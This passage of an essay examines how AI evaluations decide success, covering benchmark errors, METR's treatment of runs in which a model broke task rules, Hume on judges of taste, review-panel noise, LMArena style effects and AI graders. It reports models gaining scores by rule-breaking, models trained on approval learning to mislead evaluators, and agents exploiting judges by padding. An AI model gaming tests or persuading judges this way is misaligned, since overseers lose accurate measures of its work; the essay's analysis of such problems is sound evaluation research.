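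Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's posts, says that the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar. That makes sense if the errors affected all the models in much the same way. The old version may still have been a reasonable guide to which model was best at mathematics, even though it underestimated how many hard problems a model could solve.

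### When a success breaks the rules

Even with sound tests, somebody may have to decide whether a particular success counts. METR measures models by their *50 per cent time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. When METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks in June 2026, the model broke the rules more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. METR calculated the result in three ways.

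| Runs that broke the rules | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The same runs can give different success rates depending on how the tester counts rule-breaking. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks. It succeeds at four within the rules, gets a passing score on another four by breaking them, and fails two. Its success rate is 40 per cent if the rule-breaking runs count as failures and 80 per cent if they count as successes. If the tester excludes those runs, the rate is four out of six, or 67 per cent.

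METR's standard practice is to count runs in which the model broke the rules as failures. This is sensible for estimating how much work the model can do as instructed. But the model might have been able to do those tasks properly, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. Leaving out the runs avoids assuming either way, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The highest figure comes from the automatic scoring alone and is far outside the range where METR considers its tasks reliable. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

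The model's behaviour is the same in every row of the table and only the interpretation changes, whereas the ARC-AGI-3 scores differed because the model had different software around it. METR counts a run as rule-breaking if the model gained its score outside the "expected evaluation constraints". A test designer can write down many of these constraints in advance, but when a model does something she hadn't thought of, a person has to decide whether it was a clever solution or a violation.

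### Are these just mistakes?

One response, the *repair view*, is that people wrote some bad criteria and can write better ones. This view fits FrontierMath best. If an answer key gives 12 and the correct answer is 14, the key is wrong regardless of what anyone wanted, and Epoch can change it. The view also fits many of the software problems. Someone could add the name `get_annotation` to the description, or rewrite the test to accept any name. Programs can already check formatting, so a benchmark could also require code to pass those checks.

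The alternative, the *judgement view*, is that every criterion ultimately depends on somebody's judgement of what was wanted. The test for `get_annotation` did its original job, which was to check one programmer's change. It became a bad test when other people used it to decide whether any change solved the problem. OpenAI's auditors could call it broken only because they had an idea of what the problem required, and that idea wasn't in the test. Likewise, nothing in Lean marks the faulty version of Fermat's theorem as faulty, so we have to know which theorem the translator meant.

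These views are partly compatible, because a criterion can be repairable even if people have to say when the repair is finished. The judgement view is also hard to refute if it only means that people decide what they want, since even a perfect criterion would be perfect because it matched what they wanted. But in that form it is only a weak objection to judge-free scoring, because people can choose a question, such as whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, without their wishes affecting the answer.

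The more interesting disagreement is whether the need for judgement ever ends. On a strong version of the repair view, people can eventually finish a criterion and use it to score work that nobody foresaw, without further judgement. The judgement view, in its strong version, is that new work will keep producing cases where following the rule doesn't serve its purpose, and somebody will have to decide each one.

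If new reviewers examined the corrected FrontierMath and found hardly any errors, and still found hardly any after much better models had attempted the problems, that would be some evidence for the repair view. So far, the history of SWE-bench is evidence against that view, because the 2024 review left many faults that the 2026 audit found. This evidence isn't strong, though, because the SWE-bench problems came from discussions between programmers who never meant them as exam questions, and OpenAI now recommends that experienced developers write new ones specifically for testing models.

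Another test would be to repeat METR's study with a fuller criterion. Researchers could ask the maintainers to write down everything they require, turn as much of it as possible into automatic checks, and show the list to the models. The maintainers would then review the changes that passed, without knowing where they came from. If they accepted these about as often as human changes, the written criterion would have captured what they wanted, at least for that kind of work. If they kept rejecting changes for a shared reason that nobody had managed to write down, the judgement view would be more plausible. If each maintainer rejected different changes for different reasons, the problem would be that they wanted different things.

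The hardest test for a criterion is to train a model against it. A rule may match human judgement on ordinary work but stop matching it once a model has been trained to satisfy the rule. METR suspects that models have improved most at automatically scored tasks because developers can train on them, and warns that raising scores on such tests may not increase models' usefulness to the same degree. Researchers could train one model on the fuller criterion but not another, then have maintainers review the passing work of both. If the maintainers rejected more of the trained model's work, the criterion would still be missing something, even if it had looked complete before.

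## Is a panel's score a fact about the work or about the panel?

Testers who can't write down what makes a story good can have a named panel score it instead, and anyone can check whether the average score reached the pass mark. Critics say this reintroduces human judgement. If five editors decide whether a story passes, the measure depends on what those five people like, however precise the procedure is.

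Defenders reply that the editors' responses are part of the agent's environment, as the wind is part of a sailor's. A sailing race rewards people who use the wind well, which doesn't imply approval of the wind. A definition can likewise give an agent credit for writing what a panel likes without endorsing the panel's taste.

Both sides can agree that the editors' average was 6.4. They disagree about what we can conclude from it.

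### The Euthyphro question

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious things because they are pious, or whether those things are pious because the gods love them. We can ask the same about a panel that judges a story. Does the panel approve of the story because it is good, or is the story good because the panel approves of it?

If the panel's approval makes a story good, the panel can't be wrong, just as the members of a club can't be wrong about whom they elected president. But then the same story may stop being good when we change the panel. If the panel approves because the story is good, it is judging a quality the story already has. It can get that wrong, so we need some reason to trust it.

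Someone who uses a restated task doesn't have to answer Socrates's question, because a high enough average score is a pass whether or not the story is good. This is a sound defence of the definition, but it means a pass shows only that the agent can please this panel. Anyone who also claims that the agent can write good stories does have to answer the question, and most people who use panels want to claim something like that.

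### Hume's qualified judges

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), looked for an answer between these two. He starts with the view that beauty "exists merely in the mind", so that everyone's taste is equally right, but points out that nobody believes this about extreme cases. Ranking the minor poet John Ogilby equal to Milton would seem as absurd as thinking a molehill is as high as Tenerife.

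Hume answers that some judges are better than others, and he illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a large cask. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather strap.

According to Hume, a true judge of art has this kind of fine perception, along with good sense, practice, experience comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice. The standard of taste is the joint verdict of such judges. Hume admits that people may argue about who qualifies, but he says these are questions "of fact, not of sentiment". His standard is therefore a panel whose members must meet requirements that we can, in principle, check.

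The key in the story shows that the wine contained leather before anyone tasted it, which seems to support the view that the panel approves because the work is good. But it doesn't prove that leather makes wine worse, which depends on how people respond to the taste. Hume says that beauty belongs to our feelings, but that some qualities in objects are naturally suited to produce those feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* notes that his old-fashioned terms can be read in conflicting ways.

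On one plausible reading, beauty depends on both the work and its judges, just as whether a suitcase is too heavy for a child depends on both the suitcase's weight and the child's strength. A panel's score would then also depend on both, and it would make little sense to ask which of them the score is really about. But a suitcase also has a weight that doesn't depend on who tries to lift it, and it isn't obvious that a story has any similar measure of quality.

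We can test some of Hume's requirements without deciding which works are good. For example, a tester could replace one paragraph of a published story with a clumsier version and see which editors notice a change. This would identify the editors who perceive more, like the men who tasted the leather in the wine, but it wouldn't tell us whose preferences to follow. Hume accepts that no standard can decide between some preferences. He says a reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, without being wrong at any age.

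### When different panels disagree

*ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024) describes a 2024 study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of how readers respond to AI poetry. Porter and Machery chose five fairly short poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky. They then asked ChatGPT-3.5 for poems in each poet's style and used the first five it produced, regardless of quality.

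In one experiment, people tried to tell which poems were by the human poet and did slightly worse than chance. In the other, people tended to rate the AI poems higher on 14 qualities, including profundity and overall quality, so they were judging more than their own enjoyment. About 90 per cent of participants said they read poetry a few times a year or less.

Davis, a computer scientist, thinks the AI poems are terrible. He found that a simple rule based on rhyme scheme and stanza length could identify about 88 per cent of them. He considers a Whitman poem in the study incomparably better than ChatGPT's imitation, and calls this "close to being an objective truth". But he agrees with Porter and Machery that readers probably preferred the AI poems because they were easier to understand, and he accepts that preferring a cheerful, shallow poem may be perfectly reasonable.

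Hume could plausibly say that most of these readers lacked practice, but Porter and Machery found that people who reported more experience of poetry were not measurably better at spotting the AI poems. Readers' beliefs about who wrote a poem also affect their ratings. According to Smithsonian Magazine, people gave higher ratings to poems they believed were by humans, whoever had written them.

Unlike the poetry study, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) had a separate panel of experts. It compared the judgements of 28 writers from leading American master of fine arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing with those of 516 general readers with college degrees. Both panels read pairs of excerpts of up to 450 words, one by an MFA writer and one by an AI model, imitating the same famous author. They chose the better-written excerpt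 in each pair without knowing who had written which.

The researchers tested AI models given only instructions and sample passages ("prompted") and versions of GPT-4o that they had trained further on one author's complete works ("fine-tuned"). The table gives odds ratios for writing quality, where 1 means no preference, above 1 favours the AI, and below 1 favours the human.

| AI excerpts | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
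|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 0.13 | 1.82 |
| Fine-tuned | 1.87 | 5.42 |

The panels gave opposite verdicts on the prompted models, so whether those models wrote better than the humans depends on which panel is judging. But both panels preferred the fine-tuned models, so we don't have to decide which panel to trust for that result. The researchers estimate that the fine-tuned models would win 58 per cent of comparisons among the MFA readers and 70 per cent among the general readers.

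The MFA readers agreed with each other about the quality of the prompted excerpts more than the general readers did, scoring 0.41 against 0.08 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is one reason to treat them as Hume's true judges, but people who have trained in similar programmes might agree because they learned to dislike the same things. The MFA readers had also written the human excerpts, although nobody judged their own.

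Panels can disagree even about tasks that seem more factual. In a test of emotional intelligence, people may be asked to rate how much anger a face in a photograph expresses. Some scoring methods compare their answers with experts' judgement. Others use consensus scoring, which gives more credit for answers that more people in a sample chose. Roberts, Zeidner and Matthews reported in 2001 that expert and consensus scoring agreed poorly, so a person's score could depend on the method. This is more worrying than a disagreement about fiction, because there may well be a fact about what the person in the photograph felt, and if there is, at least one of the methods measures it badly.

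A defender of restated tasks can treat "please the MFA readers" and "please the general readers" as separate tasks and give an agent credit for each without deciding which readers have better taste. But this doesn't help someone who wants to know which excerpt is better.

### When the same kind of panel disagrees with itself

Even judges from the same profession can reach different decisions on the same question. The organisers of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, tested this in 2021 by sending 10 per cent of the submitted papers to two separate committees, neither of which knew about the experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 882 papers.

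The committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of the papers, or 23.0 per cent. Each committee accepted about 22.7 per cent, so if they had chosen at random, they would have disagreed about 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1 per cent. They did better than chance, but not by a lot. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time.

Some of these disagreements were over borderline papers. If we count decisions as consistent when a committee had marked the paper as one that could go the other way, disagreement falls to 16.0 per cent. But for 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and they reached opposite decisions. Discussion didn't do much to bring the committees into agreement. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews and 0.586 at the end.

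The committees were least consistent about the best papers. One recommended 29 papers for a special presentation and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists. This matters for testing very capable AI systems, because a panel that can reliably reject weak work may be much less reliable at identifying outstanding work.

A similar experiment at the same conference in 2014 found 25.9 per cent disagreement on 166 papers. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates this kind of noise from ordinary reviews at another conference, ICLR, from 2017 to 2025. The simulation that most closely matches the 2021 experiment produces about the same level of disagreement as that experiment found.

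One response is to define success as the probability that a committee would accept the paper, rather than as one committee's decision. If an agent submits 100 papers, each with a 30 per cent chance of acceptance, the conference will usually accept between 21 and 39. If each has a 60 per cent chance, it will usually accept between 50 and 70. A long enough test can distinguish these agents, even though any single decision depends heavily on chance.

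This removes the effect of chance, but it doesn't show whether the reviewers share an ability to recognise good research or just follow the same fashion. Beygelzimer and colleagues also mention a survey in which co-authors ranked their joint papers and disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time. Co-authors usually know their papers better than any reviewer does, so careless reading can't be the whole explanation. Some of them probably valued different things, as Hume's readers of Ovid and Horace did.

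### Work that the judges can't appreciate

A panel can agree completely and still overlook the best work. If the people who laughed at the wine tasters had been the panel, they would have failed both men even though both were right. Consensus scoring has the same flaw, because it gives a low score to someone who notices an emotion that most people miss.

A beginner at chess can't tell whether a grandmaster's move is brilliant but can see who won. A story has no comparable outcome, so judges have to assess its quality themselves. Once a story is as good as they can appreciate, improving it further earns no more marks, and may lower its score if they find the new version obscure.

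Judges can undervalue better work even when a task has a correct answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and others trained a language model only on whether its answers were correct or its programs worked. It became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In the question-answering task, judges tended to say they were unsure because the model's explanations weren't convincing. They were responding partly to the explanations, so this doesn't show that they could never have recognised the better answers.

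The fiction study is some evidence in the other direction, because the MFA readers preferred the fine-tuned AI's excerpts to those their own colleagues had written. People can often recognise quality they couldn't produce themselves, as diners and football fans do. But the readers' preference is the only evidence that the AI's excerpts were better. Wen and colleagues could use the correct answers to show that their judges had missed an improvement, whereas a similar failure in fiction might go undetected because there are no correct answers to check against.

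We could wait for later judges. Hume thought that lasting admiration was the best evidence of quality, and noted that Homer, who pleased Athens and Rome two thousand years earlier, was still admired in Paris and London. Readers in such different societies are unlikely to share local prejudices, so their agreement is better evidence than that of five editors in one city.

However, a company can't wait a century to evaluate an AI model. Later readers aren't fully independent of earlier ones either, because schools teach them to admire the classics and most neglected books never get a second chance. Hume was confident that the Roman playwright Terence would keep his "universal, undisputed empire" over people's minds, but few people read Terence now.

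Practical outcomes are a quicker check for some tasks. Besides asking an expert to judge a guide to handling reservations, a business can count its booking mistakes before and after staff start using the guide. Hume similarly says that we should judge a work by how well it achieves its purpose. But he says the purpose of poetry is to please, so checking whether a poem succeeds means asking readers again. Outcomes can replace a panel only when the work has a purpose other than the response of people like the panel.

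Another option is to help the judges. Hume observed that many people with only a faint sense of beauty can still enjoy a fine passage once somebody points it out. A critic, or the agent itself, could explain why a difficult story works, and the judges could then reread it. But letting the agent explain its own work also gives it a chance to talk the judges into a higher score.

### Persuading the judges

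*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* provides early evidence of this problem. Training a model on human approval taught it to persuade evaluators even when it was wrong. Current models are better at persuasion than many human experts, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with a total of 18,978 conversations.

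In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after exchanging messages with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them. Elite competitive debaters, who included four world champions and had researched the topics in advance, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. The AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

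Speed and length seem to explain much of the difference. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters given extra coaching. Across groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims they made predicted their success better than the number of accurate claims did. The sense among the people being persuaded that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims.

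The experiment measured opinions about policy, not scores for stories or reports, so it doesn't show how far an AI could raise a panel's marks. But it is a good reason not to let an agent talk to its judges. That may not be enough for a factual report, because the agent can put many confident claims in the report itself. Testers could have someone check the claims before the panel sees the report.

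Sometimes persuading people is the task. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. If the aim was to raise money honestly, the AI did the job better, provided its claims were true. But if the task is to write a good story, talking an editor into liking a dull one doesn't improve the story. Whoever sets a task therefore has to say which kind of influence counts towards success.

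Much of the effect of persuasion can fade with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI's remaining advantage over the humans was small but still detectable. Testers could ask judges to reread a report some months later and score it again, which is more practical than waiting for later generations to judge it.

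### Votes for style

The ranking site LMArena, originally called Chatbot Arena, is a very large panel whose members choose themselves. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

where *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two models. If the strengths are equal, each model should win half the time. If *a* is greater than *b* by 1, model A should win about 73 per cent of the time.

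These strengths combine everything that makes people vote for an answer, including its appearance. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group that ran the ranking, tried to separate style from substance by adding terms to the formula to account for differences in length and in the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. If longer answers tend to win, the formula attributes some of a wordy model's wins to length instead of the model's strength. Adding these terms changed the ranking.

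LMArena's later analysis, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, reports a coefficient of 0.2381 for length, about eight times the one for headings (0.0290) and more than ten times those for lists and bold text. A positive tone helps a little and a negative tone hurts. A competing ranking, in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load, which isn't a property of the text.

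These adjustments make it harder to rank highly by padding answers, but they don't remove judgement. An answer may be longer because it includes a step that the reader needs, and treating all length as style then lowers the score of a better answer. Somebody has to decide which features are style, and they can't do so from the votes alone.

Companies can also improve their position without improving their models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes companies testing models privately on the site without disclosing it, then reporting scores selectively. If a company tests ten equally good versions of a model, and chance gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be about 15 points too high on average. Even if the voters judged every answer sincerely, the published score would exaggerate how much they liked the model.

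### When ARC and LMArena disagree

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, compared language models on LMArena, where people vote on models' answers, and on the first two versions of ARC, whose grid puzzles have fixed answers, and found that the tests ranked the models differently. They argue that benchmarks of intelligence fail to predict what we care about, which they take to be human preference and performance on real-world tasks. They would rather measure how well models perform across a broad range of tasks, without assuming that a single trait called intelligence explains the results.

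The different rankings show that an ARC score doesn't reliably predict which model people will prefer, but not that ARC fails to measure intelligence. Many visitors to LMArena may ask questions that all the leading models can answer, in which case tone and layout could decide the vote. A model could then be much better at unfamiliar puzzles without winning more votes.

The argument also depends on which result we treat as the standard. If LMArena's voters are right about which model is better, ARC is a poor guide, but if ARC is right, the voters are poor judges of intelligence. The disagreement alone doesn't show which is right, or whether the tests simply measure different things. Researchers could check whether the rankings become more similar when they control for style and use only difficult questions. LMSYS's 2024 study included such a ranking. If the rankings still differed as much,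 style and easy questions would be less likely to explain the disagreement.

### AI judges that imitate a panel

An AI judge can learn from a panel's past verdicts. Researchers show it many pairs of answers, each marked with the one people preferred, and adjust it until it predicts those choices well. It can then score new work without asking anyone. Developers also use such judges to train other models. LMArena points out that this training can cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, so it matters whether the judge is trustworthy.

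In the GDPval study of office work, the AI grader agreed with human experts 66 per cent of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time. A grader that always gave the panel's collective verdict could agree with individual experts more often than they agree with one another, so the AI grader may fall short of the best possible agreement rate by more than five points.

If about 82 per cent of experts preferred one piece of work in every comparison and the rest preferred the other, two randomly chosen experts would agree about 70 per cent of the time (0.82² + 0.18²). An AI judge that always chose the majority's favourite would agree with a random expert 82 per cent of the time. If instead the experts were unanimous about some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, even a perfect AI judge would agree with a random expert only as often as two experts agree with each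 other. So the GDPval grader's highest possible agreement with experts is probably between 71 and 82 per cent, ignoring ties, and its actual 66 per cent could be well below that maximum.

Average agreement may also hide systematic errors. If an AI judge gives slightly too much credit for length, this may hardly matter for ordinary reports of similar length. But an agent could submit thousands of drafts to the judge, which would be impractical with five human editors, and discover that adding ten pages always raises the score. The judge also can't flag that the last thousand reports all used the same trick.

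Once a judge trained on a panel's verdicts is fixed, it scores work without further human judgement, but it still reproduces those verdicts, including any prejudices the panel had. If it gives a story 9 and a new panel of the same kind gives it 3, the researchers will normally conclude that the trained judge is wrong and retrain it. They treat the human panel as the standard, even if no human took part in the trained judge's scoring.

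AI judges can learn from outcomes instead of verdicts. A model could learn to predict whether patients recover after a treatment, rather than whether doctors approve of it. If it disagreed with the doctors, the patients' later health could show that the model was right. For stories, the nearest equivalents are sales, prizes and whether people finish the book, all of which depend on how readers respond.
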